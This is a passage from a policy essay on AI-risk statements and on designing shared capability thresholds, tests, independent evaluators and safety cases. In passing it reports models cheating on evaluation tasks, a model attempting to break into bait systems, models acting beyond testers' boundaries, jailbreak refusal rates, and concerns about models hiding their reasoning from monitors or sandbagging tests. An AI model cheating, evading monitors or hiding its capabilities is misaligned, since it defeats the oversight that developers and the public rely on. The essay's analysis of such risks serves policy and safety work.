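Surveys also show less support for stronger measures, and their results don't depend on who gets to sign a statement. In the Cybernews poll, for example, more than half of the researchers wanted a slowdown or a halt, but fewer than one in six chose a halt.

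There is a simple reason for this. A person who signs a text in good faith has to accept every clause in it, so support can't be higher than it is for the least popular clause. Suppose 80% of researchers accept each of four clauses. If their reasons for rejecting one have nothing to do with their reasons for rejecting another, the share who accept all four is

0.8⁴ ≈ 41%.

A fifth clause of the same kind would lower support to 33%. But if the same 20% reject every clause, support stays at 80% however many clauses the text contains. Anyone drafting a statement should therefore test each clause separately on a small group first. A clause that only existing opponents reject loses no further support, but one that drives away a new group should be included only if it is worth losing their support.

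A text can also be too vague to be useful. Someone who wants to spend a billion dollars on safety research and someone who wants to shut down every large data center can both sign a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". A government that reads it still doesn't know what the signatories want it to do.

### What a signature leaves out

A signature doesn't show how likely the signer thinks the harm is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% could both consistently sign the 2023 statement. Newspapers that reported it as a sign of agreement among experts were right that the signers agreed on the priority, but the statement included no shared estimate of the odds.

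A signature doesn't show why the person signed. Hinton and Bannon both supported a ban on superintelligence, though they share few political views. Some signatories fear extinction, while others fear for jobs, religious belief or national security. That variety can strengthen a coalition in a vote, but the coalition could break up as soon as someone proposes a detailed law.

Signing also doesn't commit people to anything. Musk registered a new AI company, xAI, in the same month as the pause letter, and it went on to train very large models. This doesn't prove that he was insincere, since he may have wanted everyone to pause together and been unwilling to stop alone. Signatories were not asked whether they would pause alone or only if others did, which would have been useful to know.

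Silence is just as hard to interpret. Hinton did not sign the pause letter, even though he was worried about the risks. He later explained that if researchers in America stopped, those in China would carry on. He was still working for Google at the time, and was unwilling to criticize the company in public while he was there.

Signatures on a joint statement need checking. Someone added LeCun's name to the pause letter without his consent, and he had to say publicly that he had not signed and disagreed with its premise. A signature also stays on record even if the signer's views change, so the letter LeCun did sign in 2015 shouldn't be used as evidence of what he thinks in 2026.

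*Pacing the Frontier* lacks a count of the people who had the chance to sign. To use two invented totals, 1,100 signatories would be 5.5% of those who saw the petition if it reached 20,000 employees, but 37% if it reached only 3,000 researchers. Of those who didn't sign, some will have disagreed, some will have feared for their jobs, and some will never have opened the message.

Organizers could collect much of the missing information with a short form. Each signer could give a range for the probability of catastrophe, their main reason for signing, any shares they hold in AI companies, and a finding that would make them withdraw their signature. Signers could answer anonymously, and organizers could publish only the totals. An equally short form for people who decline to sign would be even more valuable, because nobody currently hears from them.

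### Whether the statements serve the companies

Some critics describe extinction warnings, including the statements that company leaders sign, as marketing, a bid for favorable rules or a distraction from present harm. Within days of the 2023 pause letter, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors objected that such warnings are a distraction. They wrote that harm comes from what people and companies do with existing systems, and that talk of powerful digital minds hides who is responsible.

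There is some evidence for this charge. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the May 2023 statement, which committed them to nothing, but not the letter that would have stopped their work or the call for a ban. Two weeks before the statement, Altman had suggested to the US Senate that the government license powerful AI models, a requirement that an established company could meet more easily than a new one. In June, TIME reported that OpenAI had also lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI law. People have reason to doubt a leader who calls reducing the risk of extinction a global priority and then argues for lighter rules.

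Yet the charge doesn't explain most of the signatures. A nonprofit organized the May 2023 statement, and many signers were academics who would gain nothing from OpenAI's success. Hinton had just quit Google. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for something that could reduce the value of their own shares.

Whether a text serves the companies depends largely on what it calls for. A vague warning does them no harm. Licensing would put some burden on all of them, but it could protect the largest from competition. An equal slowdown for everyone would help whoever is ahead stay ahead, which may partly explain why Meta's chief executive opposes one and Anthropic's supports one, though they may also just disagree about the danger. A ban on superintelligence would hurt every company trying to build it, and the heads of the leading companies did not sign the call for one.

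Critics can therefore ask what the signatories of any statement would lose if they got what they asked for. Executives who signed the 2023 sentence stood to lose almost nothing, so their signatures are weak evidence of what they believe. If a statement called on them to open their own systems to outside inspectors by a fixed date, they would have to give something up whether or not anyone else signed. Fewer executives would sign it, but their signatures would be stronger evidence of what they believe.

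## Agreeing on limits and tests without agreeing on probabilities

Two people with very different estimates of the risk will both accept a precaution if even the more skeptical one expects it to prevent more loss than it causes.

Suppose one engineer puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 20%. Both think it would cost $10 trillion and that a proposed measure would remove a tenth of the risk. (All these figures are invented.) The most that each would pay for the measure is

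1% × 0.1 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

20% × 0.1 × $10 trillion = $200 billion.

Both accept any measure that costs less than $10 billion and reject any that costs more than $200 billion, but they disagree about those in between. The cost has to include what people lose by waiting, such as the health of patients who would have had a new drug a year earlier.

The top of the disputed range is 20 times the bottom because one engineer's estimate is 20 times the other's. A larger catastrophe would raise both ends by the same factor, so that ratio wouldn't change. A measure leaves the range only if its designers make it cheaper or more effective. The two engineers would disagree about a $15 billion testing program, but if better tests doubled the share of the risk it removes, the first engineer would pay up to $20 billion instead of $10 billion, and both would support it.

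### Making expensive measures conditional

A pause in development that costs $100 billion and removes a tenth of the risk also falls in the disputed range, and nobody is likely to find a way of doing it for $10 billion. The engineers may still be able to agree on *when* to pause. Suppose they choose a test for a dangerous ability and have these expectations:

| | First engineer | Second engineer |
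|---|---|---|
| Chance that the test is positive | 5% | 50% |
| Risk of catastrophe today | 1% | 20% |
| Risk if the test is positive | 15% | 35% |
| Risk if the test is negative | about 0.3% | 5% |
| Value of the pause today | $10 billion | $200 billion |
| Value of the pause after a positive test | $150 billion | $350 billion |
| Value of the pause after a negative test | about $3 billion | $50 billion |

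They disagree about pausing today, but both would pay the $100 billion after a positive test and neither would after a negative one, so both can sign a rule to pause only if the test is positive. The second engineer does better under this rule than by pausing immediately. An immediate pause gains her $200 billion − $100 billion = $100 billion, while the rule gains her 0.5 × ($350 billion − $100 billion) = $125 billion, because she avoids paying for a pause when the test is negative.

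Her $25 billion advantage from waiting for the result equals the expected loss from a 0.25% chance of losing $10 trillion. If waiting raises the risk of that loss by more than 0.25 percentage points, she should want the pause now.

The rule also depends on the first engineer taking a positive test seriously, which real skeptics may not do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 exchange, the median skeptic expected to raise their estimate of the risk only to 1% if METR or a similar group found that AI could replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown. At 1%, a person would pay at most $10 billion for this pause. A threshold for such skeptics needs either a cheaper response or a test they would find more alarming.

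Drawing up a threshold takes five decisions, and people have to make all of them before they see the results.

### Name the capability

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a set of rules for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. On September 1, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach this level.

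This capability is a promising candidate for a shared threshold because its importance does not depend on whether AI systems will have goals of their own. A bank's head of security who considers extinction far-fetched would still want to know that such a model exists.

Limits commonly fail at this step because people can stretch the wording. OpenAI's published examples include a series of exploits that broke out of a hardened browser when it opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system. People could disagree about whether these amount to "many" systems. OpenAI chose the cautious reading, but a company in more of a hurry could choose the other. A tighter definition might list ten widely used programs, with their latest security updates installed, and set the limit at working attacks on three of them.

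### Choose the test

A test must be able to measure the level at which the rule applies. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If a developer had promised to stop at a horizon of 40 hours, nobody could have told from these tasks whether it had kept its promise.

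In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that its measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 tasks but cheats on 20 of those 60. Its success rate is 60% if the cheating counts as success and 40% if it counts as failure. If testers exclude the 20 tasks, the rate is 40 out of 80, or 50%. If a rule sets the limit at 50%, the same model could be over it, under it or exactly on it, so the rule has to state in advance how testers will treat cheating.

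OpenAI had similar difficulties with Astra. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the material in training. OpenAI therefore built its own version from 20 serious, more recently published flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. This was a sensible fix, but 20 flaws are a small sample, and OpenAI chose them itself.

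OpenAI also gave models the hardest tasks from the exercise that led to the Hugging Face attack, and added surrounding systems as bait for them to break into. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break into these systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. How reassuring Astra's result is depends on the number of tests. For example, no attempts in 300 trials would still be compatible with a true rate of about 1%, which would mean about 200 attempts among 20,000 agents. A threshold for rare behavior should therefore specify how many trials a model has to pass.

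### Choose who runs it

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the evaluation before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, but readers can't know whether OpenAI would have approved a more damaging post unchanged.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI and promised the evaluators "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). By the end of November, both companies had announced agreements.

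| Company | Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | assess risks, incidents and company practices | no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Accenture, through its AI business Faculty | evaluate models and try to make them misbehave | early stage; Anthropic pays |
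| OpenAI | Apollo Research | find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | six people for four months |
| OpenAI | METR | look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | that run only, at first |
| OpenAI | Transluce | check the quality and coverage of alignment tests | six weeks; cannot publish results on internal-only models |
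| OpenAI | Goodfire | study the inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Anthropic has come closer to what it promised. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing the redacted material. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted a good deal of control over what outside reviewers published.

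OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that, by OpenAI's own account, METR's assignment is narrower than what METR proposed in October. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. But OpenAI may not remove a finding just because it is unfavorable, and if it refuses to confirm something an employee has told Apollo, Apollo can report the refusal.

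In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. This is the most important gap for anyone interested in thresholds, because an assessor could do excellent work on how models behave and never learn whether the company had responded to a threshold as it said it would.

Money can also compromise a tester. Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no shares in the company they assess and do not depend on it financially (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Yet it pays for Accenture's work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since an agreement in December 2025. Evaluators argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). Nonprofits can avoid such ties only if somebody else pays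 them, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field still lacks a viable way to fund the work (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*).

Independent testers also need secure facilities. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that during tests by two outside partners, its models had acted beyond the boundaries the testers intended.

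### Fix the response

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk below acceptable levels. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy matched each level of capability with required safeguards and included a commitment to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. The new version relies on a roadmap for safety work, published risk reports and outside review. It separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what Anthropic will do itself, and has an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

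Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had pushed for the change for about a year. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he takes significant responsibility for it and writes that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. He also rejects the idea that Anthropic should bind itself to pause alone, though he concedes that the company let people believe it had done so. A commenter on the LessWrong copy recalled that in almost every conversation he'd had on the subject, Anthropic employees had told him that the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it.

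The calculation from the start of the section supports part of Karnofsky's case. If one company stops and a rival builds the same system a month later, the pause removes almost none of the risk, while the company that stopped bears the full loss. Even someone who puts the risk at 20% might refuse to pause under those conditions. But outsiders can't easily rely on a pledge that depends on who is ahead, because they can't see how far ahead anyone is. A developer could instead promise both a modest response that it will always carry out, such as keeping a model off the market for 60 days, and a full pause if named competitors accept the same test and the same pause.

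OpenAI has kept its rule so far, but the rule leaves it a lot of discretion. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks before it releases a model at the "High" level. At the higher "Critical" level, it must also do this during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted a large run for future versions of Astra on August 28, but was still holding back some small experiments in September. The threshold was only part of the reason for the pause, since OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the attack and the early evidence about Astra.

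OpenAI released Astra on September 3, two days after announcing that the model was Critical, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). It limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests with *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, 85 of every 1,000 such requests would get past the model itself, and OpenAI would rely on its other safeguards to stop them. Readers may disagree about whether this is sufficient or reckless, and the word "sufficiently" is too vague to settle the disagreement. A shared rule would need a pass mark that both sides had accepted before OpenAI ran the tests.

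### Say who may change the rule

On August 18, while OpenAI was still working out whether Astra was Critical, it disclosed that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The company may well have been strengthening it after a bad summer. But when a developer changes a rule just as its own model approaches the limit, outsiders can't easily tell whether the change improves the rule or just suits the developer.

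Anthropic revises its policy often and had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) by July 8. Not every revision loosened it. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. Tests in this field go out of date within months, so a rule that nobody could change would soon be useless.

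Developers could deal with this by committing to loosen a rule only with the consent of someone outside management, and only for models whose training has not yet begun. They could still tighten a rule at once. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee might take on part of this role. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign for nonprofit control of OpenAI, quotes committee member Zico Kolter, who said during a trial that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed. He reported no resistance. The public doesn't know when or why the committee made these requests, so it can't judge how strict the committee is.

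### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long had to write them. OpenAI has proposed preparing them before large training runs. This would shift the burden of proof toward developers, as Yoshua Bengio asked the UN Security Council to do.

The four claims Apollo will examine at OpenAI show what such an argument might contain: training did not reward models for subverting their developers, strong tests do not bring out such behavior, models have not tried it while employees were using them, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The first three are reasons to think a model lacks the tendency, and the last is a reason to think people would notice it.

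Suppose two reviewers agree that there is a 10% chance a model has the tendency despite the first three claims. One thinks monitors would miss it 20% of the time, which leaves a risk of

0.1 × 0.2 = 2%.

The other reviewer thinks that a model able to fool the tests could also disguise its reasoning. She puts the chance of a miss at 80%, so her figure is 8%. They now know to ask for an experiment in which testers train models to hide their intentions and count how many the monitors catch. They could then agree, for instance, that a large run goes ahead only if the monitors catch at least nine out of ten.

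Currently, OpenAI would both write the case and decide whether to accept it. Transluce will see some of the documents, which is a start, but nobody outside the company can reject a case.

### The White House accord and the law

On September 29, Donald Trump and six companies signed a safety accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was also considering whether to give the framework legal force.

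On December 3, US officials met the accord's signatories and agreed on deadlines. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that by December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for controls that keep models out of systems they should not enter. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards, and it "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance.

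OpenAI presents its November agreements as part of its commitments under the accord, and Anthropic had given METR access a month before that. In early December the deadlines were still ahead. Oddly, auditors are to start a month before the standards are due. Each company will write its own standards, and the published milestones do not include any capability at which a company has to stop or delay anything. All six companies could therefore comply fully and still each have a different limit.

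A law can bind companies that would prefer not to sign an agreement. Illinois has an audit law, and a developer can't escape a legal duty by revising its own policy. But if auditors only have to check whether a company followed its own rules, the company with the vaguest rules will find it easiest to pass.

California is trying to hold OpenAI to its promises through older laws. In its November lawsuit, the state alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke the law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the company's safety promises deceptive and wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the disputed practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the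 Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replies that the state is singling it out for an industry-wide problem. If California wins, companies will find it harder to ignore the thresholds they publish, though they may respond by promising less. A legal minimum on what they must publish would limit that.

### Objections from both sides

Skeptics can object that a threshold turns a disputed theory into a rule. If a law requires tests for AI that could escape human control, a company has to pay for those tests even if its engineers think the idea of such an escape is confused, and the public may take the law as proof that the danger is real. Thresholds can also burden ordinary users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might wrongly slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026)).

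One partial solution is to start with harms whose mechanism nobody disputes. OpenAI's safeguards for Astra cover both criminals using the model and the model acting without permission, and a skeptic who doubts the second risk can still support guarding against the first. A rule can also have an expiry date and state which test results would relax it, so that years of negative results can lead to looser limits.

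The choice of what to test still reflects somebody's priorities. Researchers who study social harm might reasonably want a limit on how often a police facial recognition system picks out the wrong person, and making the same five decisions would give them one.

People who want development to stop have the opposite complaint, that thresholds permit work nobody should be doing. They have a good example in Astra, which OpenAI released two days after calling it Critical.

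Supporters of thresholds can reply that OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development for weeks, and that someone who puts the risk at 1% would never have agreed to a general halt. People who agree to a threshold can also still campaign for a ban. But the complaint does justify demanding that at least one level lead to a stop that the developer cannot lift on its own judgment.

The most worried researchers also need to know that the limit leaves enough time. Suppose an ability doubles every four months, developers test for it every three months, and safeguards take two months to install. In the worst case a model crosses the limit just after a test, and five months pass before the safeguards work. The ability has by then grown by a factor of

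2^(5/4) ≈ 2.4.

The limit therefore has to be set at about 42% of the level people consider dangerous. If that level were a time horizon of 100 hours, the limit would be about 42 hours, far more than METR's tasks could reliably measure in May. In cybersecurity, about seven months passed between the first model OpenAI treated as High, in February, and the first Critical one. That was enough time to prepare, but the next step may come faster.

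Nate Soares expects people to pass the point of no return without noticing, and none of this fully addresses that concern. If a system can recognize a test and hide what it can do, an early limit will not help. Someone who thinks this is likely can still accept a threshold as better than nothing, but has no reason to accept it as a substitute for stopping.

### A checklist

A threshold is shared if people who disagree about the risk have agreed, before they know the test result, to act on it. A published threshold is not shared if only the developer, or nobody, can answer the questions below.

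- Has someone who puts the risk below 1% accepted the rule, and someone who puts it above 10%?
- Would two teams of testers who never spoke to each other reach the same verdict on the same model?
- Can the test measure abilities well above the limit, and do testers know how to score a run in which the model cheated?
- Can the testers publish a bad result without the developer's permission?
- What does the developer have to stop doing, for how long, and does this still apply if its rivals carry on?
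- Who outside the company has to consent before it can loosen the rule?
- Which results would lead everyone to relax the limit?
- Has the rule ever delayed something the developer wanted to do?
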